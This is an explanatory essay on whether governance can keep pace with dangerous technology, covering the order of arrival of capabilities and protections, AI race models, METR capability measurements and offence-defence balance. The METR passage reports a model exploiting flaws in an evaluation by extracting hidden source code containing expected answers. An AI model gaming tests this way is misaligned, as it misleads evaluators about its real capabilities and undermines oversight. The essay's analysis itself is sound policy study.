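# Can governance keep pace with dangerous technology? The order in which capabilities and protections arrive

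## What the order of arrival means and why it matters

A *dangerous capability* is a technology that makes mass harm possible through misuse, accident or loss of control. Examples include a method for making a virus more contagious and an AI model that can break into a power grid's computers without human help. People respond to such capabilities with *protective technologies*, which prevent, block or limit the harm (vaccines, software patches, sensors), and with *protective institutions*, such as laws, agencies, inspection systems and agreements between states.

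How much harm a technology does can depend on which of these arrives first. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, illustrates the point with ships and vaccines. He sees no strong reason why long sea voyages had to begin before vaccination; Chinese sources document inoculation against smallpox from 1549, and the practice may be centuries older. Had vaccines come first, he argues, the New World would have escaped massive pandemics. The ships and the medicine would have been the same. (Sandberg takes for granted that somebody would have carried the vaccines across the Atlantic and given them to people, which is a task for institutions more than for inventors.)

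One laboratory, company or state can discover a dangerous capability on its own, but protection against it may need a working defence, a law, a way to check compliance, an agreement among rivals and somebody able to enforce it. If protection usually takes longer, technologies will tend to arrive in the dangerous order, with the capability before the protection, unless people intervene. Whether governance can keep pace depends on how much longer protection takes and whether anyone can shorten the delay.

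### Bostrom's argument for changing the order

Deliberately trying to change the order is called *differential technological development*. Nick Bostrom (2002) defined it in *Existential Risks* as delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

Bostrom, a philosopher, thought governments probably cannot prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers with limited surveillance, and when the technology needs neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough. If most producers stop making ozone-destroying chemicals, for example, most of the damage stops. But if the banned technology is a destructive machine that can copy itself in the wild, a single breach might be enough to cause human extinction. For technologies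 of that kind, Bostrom wanted policy to focus on the speed and order of development, which he thought it could influence to some extent.

His main example was advanced nanotechnology, specifically an "assembler", a still-hypothetical machine that could build a wide range of objects to atomic precision from a design and raw materials. He supposed that dangerous self-replicating devices would be much easier to build than a defensive system against them. In the safe order, defenders deploy their system before many independent powers hold the offensive capability. In the dangerous order, the assembler spreads first, and sooner or later somebody releases a replicator. Bostrom noted that once many parties share a secret or a technology, it is extremely hard to stop it spreading further. If the world was about to get the order wrong, he saw only one way out, which was to restrict assemblers everywhere,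 under thorough monitoring, until the defences were ready, and to use force against states that refused. Such a drastic remedy gives some idea of how much the order matters.

By the same reasoning, Bostrom counted superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, among the technologies worth having early, because it would speed up work on nanotechnology and so shorten the "period of vulnerability" between the replicators and the defences. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, objects that this is not obvious, since superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He also argues that informed people often disagree about which technologies are defensive. Critics of "Star Wars", the American programme to build a shield against long-range missiles, argued that a country safe from retaliation would be more likely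 to strike first. A vaccine can also serve an attacker who keeps it for his own side, though Nielsen thinks vaccines protect on balance. These objections don't refute the claim that order matters, but they do mean that a funder who wants to speed up "defence" has to keep checking, with independent advice, what the technology is actually good for.

Bostrom's argument rests on a premise that he later generalized as the *technology completion conjecture*. The introductory essay *Differential technological development* takes the conjecture from his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It holds that unless research and development effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Read strictly, this cannot be quite right, because resources and time are finite, as Sandberg points out, and there must be fairly simple machines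 that nobody will ever build. Sandberg takes seriously the narrower claim that people will eventually obtain the significant capabilities that somebody wants.

The conjecture does not include a timeline, however. Charles Babbage conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and builders finished most of it in 1991. Workshops in his own day could probably have met the tolerances, so physics did not cause that delay of more than a century and a half. A person can therefore accept the conjecture and still think that people can influence timing, which is Bostrom's own answer to those who call it futile to steer technology. When a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances all matter, and funding decisions affect all three.

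If the conjecture is false, permanent renunciation also becomes possible. Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. He compares them to the locks on his house, which are worth having even though they would not stop a determined burglar. Sandberg's survey of past prohibitions suggests that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail for things that people badly want and can make cheaply in places that are hard to watch, and none of the bans he reviewed was completely effective. The order of arrival matters most for cheap, portable, desirable technologies because there is least hope of avoiding them altogether.

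### Order, gradualness and date

Someone who wants a technology to come "more slowly" may want a better order of arrival, a more gradual change, or a later date. A policy can achieve one of these without achieving the others.

Desktop machines can print DNA on demand. It would be better if screening software that blocks dangerous sequences were ready before cheap printers reached thousands of laboratories. This depends on the order in which the two arrive, so delaying both by ten years would not achieve it, because the printers would still come first by the same margin.

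Gradualness refers to the size of the steps in which a technology advances. When the steps are small, people see accidents and near misses while the stakes are still low, and they can design protections with a fair idea of what they are protecting against. When a technology jumps suddenly, they have to do most of that work in advance, with only a partial understanding of the dangers. Delay can make the jump bigger. If AI developers stopped training new models for several years while computer chips kept improving, the first models after the pause might be far more capable than the last ones before it.

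Delaying a dangerous technology leaves time for work that nobody has specified yet, such as public debate, new norms and new institutions. Scientists who want a society-wide conversation before anyone edits inheritable human genes are asking for such a delay. Delay is imprecise and does little good if nobody uses the time, but it does not require anyone to predict correctly which defence must come before which danger.

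### The exposure window

When a dangerous capability arrives before adequate protection against it, the time between the two is the *exposure window*. A longer window leads to more harm. If protection comes first, there is no window.

Suppose each month that a dangerous capability exists without protection carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. The chance of getting through n months safely is 0.99^n, so the cumulative risk is 1 − 0.99^n. That risk is about 21% if protection arrives 24 months late and about 11% if it arrives 12 months late. Halving the delay removes nearly half the risk, even though the capability is just as dangerous.

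The 1% is illustrative. At 0.1% a month, the risk over a two-year window is about 2.4%. The example also assumes that the hazard stays constant, which is unlikely if the capability spreads to more people. If the monthly chance instead climbs steadily from zero to 2% over the two years, the risk over the whole window is still about 21%, but protection that arrives after 12 months now leaves a risk of only about 6%, because most of the danger is in the second year. If the hazard is worst at the beginning, catching up quickly helps less and having protection ready beforehand helps more.

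The other assumption is that protection works fully on the day it arrives. Passing a law or developing a defence in a laboratory does not close the window by itself, because protection often comes in pieces, as when a software company issues a patch and half its customers fail to install it. If protection arrived after two years and only halved the monthly hazard, to 0.5%, the cumulative risk would keep rising and reach about 30% after four years.

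### Why law runs late, and why acting early is hard

The legal scholar Gary Marchant did much to establish the term *pacing problem* for the tendency of law and regulation to change more slowly than the technology they govern. The complaint is now common in discussions of AI. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, Lan Xue of Tsinghua University calls this problem probably the greatest obstacle to effective governance. In the same report, Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, objects that an international standard on AI risk management took four to five years to develop. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a similar complaint about safety research, which he thinks progresses linearly at best while capabilities grow exponentially. His claim is an expert's impression, and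 the report gives no measurement to support it.

Laws that change slowly can still cover new technologies. A statute against fraud, for example, applies to fraud by email without amendment because it prohibits deception by any means. The pacing problem arises when a technology creates a harm that existing rules do not cover or that regulators cannot detect.

The difficulty with acting earlier is known as the *Collingridge dilemma*, after David Collingridge, a British writer on the control of technology. Early in a technology's life, control is easy because few people use it and little depends on it, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, businesses, habits and livelihoods have grown up around the technology and made it hard to control. Sandberg notes that, as a result, the people with a stake in a technology are rarely aware of it when they could influence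 it most.

Governments sometimes escape the dilemma. In 1995 states adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used one in battle. The International Committee of the Red Cross called this the first advance ban on a weapon of military interest since states outlawed exploding bullets in 1868. But this was an easy case, because anyone could see in advance what a blinding laser would do and, according to Sandberg, overall interest in such weapons appears low.

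### The measured pace of AI

The best-known measure of how fast AI is moving comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The tasks cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours, or that it can do everything a person does in two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found a similar doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, but 89 days for the period since 2024. The older set gave 109 days for that later period, so the faster rate depends partly on the choice of tasks. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its tracker,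 *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

METR's test no longer had enough long tasks to measure the most capable models well. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that would take a person eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. Cheating also made the results harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated runs in which the model had exploited flaws in the test, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

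METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November 2026. The assessment adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where success takes judgment. When they were asked to design new evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. The growth rate looks more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those human times, however, could shift the horizons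 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

AI performs worse on real work than on METR's tests. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do inside companies, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives him some support. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, which implies a horizon of a few hours, far below the 16-hour limit of METR's tests. But the estimate was 23% in March, so progress on real work has been fast too.

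AI also shows signs of speeding up its own development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found benchmark scores for models from Anthropic, another leading developer, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions about the causes and the risk because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

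Even the older, slower rate leaves institutions little time. The AI risk standard took at least four years. If the length of the tasks a model can do doubles every seven months, it will double about seven times in four years, an increase of more than a hundredfold.

Closing the exposure window takes several steps. Somebody has to build a defence that works, legislators have to make rules, inspectors have to find a way to verify compliance, rivals have to agree to the same limits although each fears losing a race, and somebody has to enforce those limits against a violator. With nuclear weapons, states began most of these steps only after the first bombs had fallen. The delays add up if each step must wait for the one before, but if people can work on all the steps at once, the slowest one determines how long the window stays open.

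## How competition speeds discovery and weakens precaution

Rivals who want to be first develop a dangerous capability sooner, and they have a reason to skip any precaution that slows them down. They may all prefer a more careful pace but still race, because each expects to lose if it alone holds back. How much caution they give up depends largely on how close the race is and how much each would mind losing.

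### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

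A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, or how much the team minds that last outcome. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the follower, since that is its chance of success. If it accepts defeat instead, the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower values that success at 1 − e, so accepting defeat is worth s(1 − e). Undercutting the leader therefore pays when

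s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

To remove the follower's reason for trying to win, the leader must limit its own safety to D/e, where D is its lead and e is the level of enmity. If D is at least as large as e, the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The follower does not win in either case.

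Extra teams make matters worse here because they tend to narrow the gap between the best two. What the teams know about each other also matters. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, and a higher maximum means that ability counts for more relative to corner-cutting. With enmity at 1 and the maximum at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

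| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in this model because a team that doesn't know where it stands gains little, on average, from giving up a little safety. The other patterns have exceptions. When enmity is low and capability counts for little, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own. And when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for a lot, adding competitors reduces the danger, because only weak teams take chances in that case and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

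### Luck, secrecy and the follower's position

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. They call a race *decisive* if a small advantage in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. As the role of luck shrinks to zero, they recover the D/e formula. As luck matters more, cutting corners improves a racer's chance of winning by less, and the racers usually become more careful.

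Luck also affects whether openness makes a race safer. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may find that they are close and abandon precautions, or that they are far apart and have little reason to compete. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the danger from revealing a close race outweighs the benefit of revealing a wide gap only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. Otherwise, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than each side knowing only its own.

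Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical cases in which secrecy and disclosure each sped up a race, as their theory predicts. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had 4. Secrecy had led the United States to race against a lead that did not exist. With Sputnik, it was disclosure that sped up the race. The launch revealed that the Soviets were slightly ahead in satellites, and Eisenhower, who had given the speed of the American programme a low priority, reversed himself. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases are not an independent test of it.

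Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are less pessimistic about competition. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither controls. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety knowledge. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, both hold back out of self-interest. Between those levels, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

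This result depends on firms judging the danger correctly. A firm that underestimates the chance of disaster will behave as it would in the low-danger case. The firms also count only their own lost profits, though Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about wider losses.

A state that is far behind in a technology race can still be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that choose between deploying a risky technology now and waiting until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower tends to wait unless it catches up. A capable follower facing a bitter enemy may instead gamble on deploying while it is still behind. In that case, catching up reduces the shared danger because the follower no longer needs to gamble.

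### When safety research and regulation help

Safety research can reduce a technology's risk without requiring anybody to slow down, but people may respond to a safer technology by using it more boldly. Suppose a state can deploy a modest version of a weapon with a 5% chance of disaster or a powerful version with a 30% chance, and it judges the powerful one too risky. Researchers then cut the powerful version's risk to 15%, and the state deploys it instead. The chance of disaster has tripled from 5% to 15%, even though the research made the powerful version safer.

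Stafford and colleagues find that this *risk compensation* can weaken or reverse the benefit of safety work when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest versions. If they already are, they cannot switch to a riskier version, so safer designs help. Research that makes a reckless option tolerable therefore needs to be paired with some limit on its use, whereas research on systems already in use is more reliably beneficial.

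Regulation can also do harm. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which careless teams work faster than careful ones but risk losing everything they have won. Suppose careless teams work 1.5 times as fast and lose everything with probability p. If every team is careless, the prize comes 1.5 times as quickly, but they keep it with probability 1 − p. The racers as a group gain from carelessness when 1.5 × (1 − p) is greater than 1, or when p is below about 0.33.

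Each team is still tempted to be careless well beyond that point. A careless team gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one, while a careful team gets half against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. Averaged over the two kinds of rival, a careless team gets three-quarters of the prize and a careful team gets a quarter. The careless team also gets its share faster, but risks losing it. By this calculation, a team does better by being careful only if ¼ is greater than ¾ × 1.5 × (1 − p), which requires p above about 0.78.

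Between 0.33 and 0.78, all the teams would be better off if they were all careful, but teams that copy whoever is doing best will become careless. Han and colleagues think regulation helps in this range. Above it, fear of disaster already keeps teams careful, and below it, regulation may hold back work that benefits the group. These figures apply to a short race for a very large final prize. When the prize is far away and most of a team's gains come along the way, careful strategies do better even without regulation.

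A 33% chance of disaster is an odd threshold for leaving a technology alone, and it comes from counting only the racers' gains and losses. Han and colleagues got the same result when they spread the losses from a disaster among the racers. But an engineered virus or an AI attack on a hospital network would mostly hurt people outside the race. If a regulator counts the harm to those people, precautions become worthwhile at a far lower risk.

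The regulator must also know the risk and the speed advantage, which are hard to know early in a technology's life. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way round this. Teams choose whether to sign an agreement to work safely. Those that refuse may take risks openly and without penalty. If a team signs and then cheats, its partner or an outside body slows it down, and the arrangement depends on this penalty. A team that is willing to sign also stops taking precautions if its rival refuses. In the simulations, this arrangement produces more safety in the middle band than punishment alone, and it doesn't restrict useful risk-taking where the danger is low.

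### How people and laboratories behave

These models assume that people respond to a rival's position. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this assumption with 338 participants playing in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

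The hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance failed. Players behaved no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate measure of their risk appetite did not predict their choices. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the most robust was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to play less safely, but the evidence for this is weaker, since the effect of race position was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Both findings need to be tested in a new experiment. Players also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment cannot show how people behave when their choices could harm strangers.

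During the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He privately urged the government to delay, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, and some of the physicists remained worried until the first test. The project continued partly because of fear of a German bomb. Despite the race, the physicists calculated the risk and found that the catastrophe was improbable. But competition probably made them more willing to accept the remaining doubt.

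Officials now say similar things about AI. Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of defense, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This comes close to declaring high enmity in Armstrong's sense, since it treats a rival's victory as a greater danger than an AI that does not do what its makers intend. Companies face similar pressure from commercial competition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a developer that delays a release for more testing and risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

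Competition can also strengthen precaution if customers, employees or governments reward care. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls this a "race to the top" and says the company has tried to get AI developers to compete on safety. But he no longer thinks this is enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that developers must also slow the growth of capabilities, and that limiting its rate requires coordination across the industry. The step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. This exposes the company to scrutiny but slows it much less than a limit on development would.

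### Promises to stop if a model becomes dangerous

A *conditional safety commitment* is a promise to have safeguard Y in place if a model reaches capability X. For example, a company might promise that if a model can substantially help someone make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until the company's security can keep thieves from copying it.

Such promises appeal to people who disagree about when dangerous AI capabilities will arrive. A developer who thinks they are decades away can sign without expecting to give up much, and one who thinks they are months away gets a rule that takes effect in time. But the whole burden falls at once, when the company has a valuable model, an unfinished safeguard and competitors close behind. In the 2013 model's terms, the company has promised complete safety whatever its lead turns out to be.

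Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was a prominent commitment of this kind. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the company's unconditional pledge to pause, and the new policy's conditions for holding back refer to competitors. The race models would predict this, because a developer that can be cautious only when its rivals' behaviour allows it has an incentive to write that condition into its promises.

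A serious argument for such a change is that if a careful developer stops and a careless one carries on, the careless one builds the technology. Amodei argues more broadly that refusing to build AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers.

The two-team model gives this defence less support than one might expect. In the earlier example, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 races with safety of 0.4. If it publicly commits to complete safety instead, the follower can win with safety just below 0.8 and has no reason to go lower. The leader loses, but the chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 20%. The leader is also no worse off by its own measure, because it values the rival's success at half its own, and 0.8 × 0.5 equals the 0.4 it could have expected from racing. With enmity at 1, it would get nothing from the rival's victory and would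 have a strong reason to break its promise.

This arithmetic assumes a follower who also wants to avoid disaster and cuts safety no more than it must. If a third team is close behind, the follower also comes under pressure and safety falls again. A rival that underestimates the danger might have cut safety anyway. So the case for keeping up with competitors depends on how careless they are, and a company has an obvious interest in believing they are careless.

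Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares one company's restraint with a rule that binds everybody. His model follows three laboratories from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months. Under a common limit on the share of compute that goes into research, chosen to suit all three, it would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. If only one laboratory adopts the limit, its rivals slow down somewhat, so its restraint helps, but much less than the common rule.

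Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of commercial competition so that racing laboratories would choose that speed. Given those assumptions and others about how quickly safety research yields benefits, his calculation estimates how much slower the same companies would choose to go if they decided together. It cannot show that competition will shorten the period to 18 months, because he assumed that figure. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, no level of competition is consistent with the research effort he assumed.

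Gan's separation of the causes is useful even if his numbers are wrong. Each laboratory hopes to win the prize by arriving first, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In his model, removing the contest for the prize alone would eliminate over 90% of the extra risk from racing, or 69% if the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%. The contest's share is smaller if each laboratory must first bear all the danger it creates, because a laboratory that ignores part of the danger gives more weight to every gain from speed, including the prize. Averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed, the contest accounts for 65% of the extra risk, or 44% with the 25% starting point. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six American technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety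 controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in his model it does not slow the race.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Unlike most technologies, AI helps to invent its successors, since a model that writes code and runs experiments can take over part of the work of building the next model. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly for this reason. He runs an AI company and can see evidence that outsiders cannot, but he was also arguing for a policy that the claim supports.

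The recent speed-up that METR measured in Anthropic's models is consistent with what he says, but more computing power or more staff could also have caused it. Faster coding also does not speed up research by the same amount. Suppose writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes that half ten times as fast. The project then takes 55% of its former time, so it is less than twice as fast overall. Its speed now depends mainly on choosing the right experiment, waiting for it to run and judging the result, and METR's staff found models weak at work that takes judgment.

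If the feedback does become strong, it would speed up research and also turn a short lead in time into a very large lead in capability. Gan assumes that, for the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end of the period he considers as at the beginning. The leading laboratory then takes about 15 months to make the first half of the progress and only 3 to make the second. A rival following the same path three months behind would be only halfway when the leader finished.

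In the D/e formula, a larger lead gives the leader more room for caution. But a rival who expects the winner's advantage to compound will mind losing more, especially in the months before anyone has a large lead. Gan also assumes that three-quarters of the danger falls in those last three months, which is bad timing for people trying to build protection because new rules or defences would have the least time to catch up.

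### Is there really a race?

Some politicians and industry groups in the United States use the idea of a race to argue against regulating AI. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples. The Trump administration titled its AI plan "Winning the Race" and used it to call for removing barriers to innovation. A technology trade group supported a proposed ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, calling it important in the race against China. Senator Ted Cruz contrasted outracing China and burdening American developers with European-style rules. If such arguments succeed, competition delays protection as well as hastening the danger. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, also thought that race dynamics lead directly to more lobbying for deregulation, though this was not a finding of the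 study.

The law professors Arbel and Tokson think the race is largely a misleading metaphor. Unlike the race to the Moon, competition in AI has no end point. A country could make a military lead permanent only by conquering or crippling its rival, which they say is a war of domination and should be debated as one. They also think commercial leads are fragile, since customers can switch between similar models and care about price and reliability as well as intelligence.

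Knowledge also spreads to competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. Competitors can also train their models on a leader's outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing so through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader that moves faster may simply speed up its rivals too.

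Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads last. A few countries and companies have led for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because those leads depend on factories, capital and practical know-how that nobody can download. AI that improves itself might also produce a lasting lead, but Arbel and Tokson doubt it, arguing that returns to research usually diminish and that chips and electricity would become the bottleneck. The central question in the dispute is whether a small lead compounds. If it does, the race has something like a finish line after all, and if it doesn't, governments are taking large risks for a temporary advantage.

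The reply to Arbel and Tokson is that developers will cut corners if they believe arriving first is an advantage, whether or not it is. Arbel and Tokson themselves warn that talk of a race may create one, as each country reads the other's investment as a threat. Their argument concerns the contest between nations, and they accept that ordinary commercial pressure would remain without it. They expect companies to take time for testing despite that pressure, if only to avoid being sued. That is plausible for harms that a court can trace to a product, but less so for a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed what the company could pay.

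In the terms of the 2013 model, Arbel and Tokson argue that enmity should be lower than politicians suppose, because losing a temporary lead does little harm. Lower enmity would allow more caution, but the leaks they describe also shorten the lead, which allows less. If both fell by half, the ratio of lead to enmity (D/e) would stay the same.

Rapid copying leaves everyone less time to prepare defenses against a new capability. A careful first developer can keep a dangerous model locked up, but it cannot hide for long that such a model is possible. If a competitor needs only four months to follow, defenders have about four months before someone else has the capability.

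## Why defences usually come after the capability they answer

Defenders usually need longer to prepare than a rival needs to copy a dangerous capability. They tend to start late, because it is hard to design a defence against something nobody has seen. They also have to protect every weak point, while an attacker needs to find only one, and they have to deploy a defence as well as invent it. Often nobody wants to pay for it. All of these patterns have exceptions, and in some fields defenders gain the advantage if both sides keep investing.

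### Threats nobody has seen

A programmer cannot repair a flaw that nobody has found, and a vaccine maker usually needs the microbe or its genetic sequence. A *zero-day* is a software flaw that an attacker knows about and the software's makers do not, so the makers have had zero days to fix it. Stuxnet, an American and Israeli cyberattack on an Iranian nuclear facility, exploited four zero-days in Windows, as Garfinkel and Dafoe note in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019).

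In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic, found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that people had missed for 27 years and that an attacker could have used to crash servers remotely. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and the model's skill at them came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. A developer may therefore learn what a model can do only after building it, and defenders elsewhere learn later still.

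Accidents are hard to anticipate too. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in complex, tightly connected systems, small failures combine in ways no designer can foresee. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) borrows this argument and expects the same when companies connect AI agents to such systems.

Some defences work without anyone knowing the threat in advance. Face masks protect against many airborne diseases, and a login that requires a code as well as a password stops many kinds of intruder. People can prepare such general defences early, though these usually only reduce the harm.

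### One opening is enough

Garfinkel and Dafoe use the hypothetical example of a defender building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border is worth much less than half as much as a complete one, because the attacker can go round it. France's Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications, covered part of the country's eastern frontier but not the border with Belgium, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Cost seems to have been a significant reason for the gap. If France and Germany had both spent twice as much, France might have done better.

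The *offence-defence balance* is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe wanted to know how it changes when both sides invest more. In their model of software security, a system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, the defender finds D, and a flaw that the defender has found is of no use to the attacker. The attacker can then expect to hold

A × (N − D) / N

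usable flaws. In the table below, the system has 100 flaws and both sides find the same number. The middle column follows the model. The right-hand column changes one assumption and supposes that defenders repair only a quarter of the flaws they find.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if defenders repair all they find | Usable by the attacker if defenders repair a quarter |
|---|---|---|
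| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 44 |
| 90 | 9 | 70 |
| 100 | 0 | 75 |

When an attacker and a defender each find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the defender's work hardly hinders the attacker. The security researcher Eric Rescorla used this reasoning to question whether looking for flaws is worthwhile. But as the defender gets close to finding every flaw, fewer are left for the attacker to use. More investment on both sides therefore helps the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and helps the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a large enough defending army can hold the whole front.

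The model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently and that programmers add no new ones. If both sides use similar tools and tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. If programmers keep adding flaws, the defender has to find them faster than they appear.

The right-hand column shows how much depends on repair. Defenders never gain the advantage, however thoroughly both sides search, unless they repair more than half of the flaws they find before attackers can use them. If they repair half or fewer, better tools for finding flaws would keep helping attackers.

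Missile defence may never reach a turning point. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. On average, two missiles get through in an attack of ten, and twenty get through in an attack of a hundred. The defender could in theory fill the sky with interceptors, but they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones have a better chance of covering the whole space around a target, because they can hover, coordinate and destroy several attackers in turn, though this is far from certain.

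The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the balance between offence and defence rarely changes, citing a graph of deaths in conflict that shows no clear long-run trend despite centuries of new weapons. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* accepts that the missing trend hints at some kind of stability, but argues that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. For example, fear of nuclear retaliation may have prevented wars and kept deaths low, although no country has a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack.

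### From invention to installation

In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later a malicious program called WannaCry used that flaw to spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals, because many organisations had not installed the fix.

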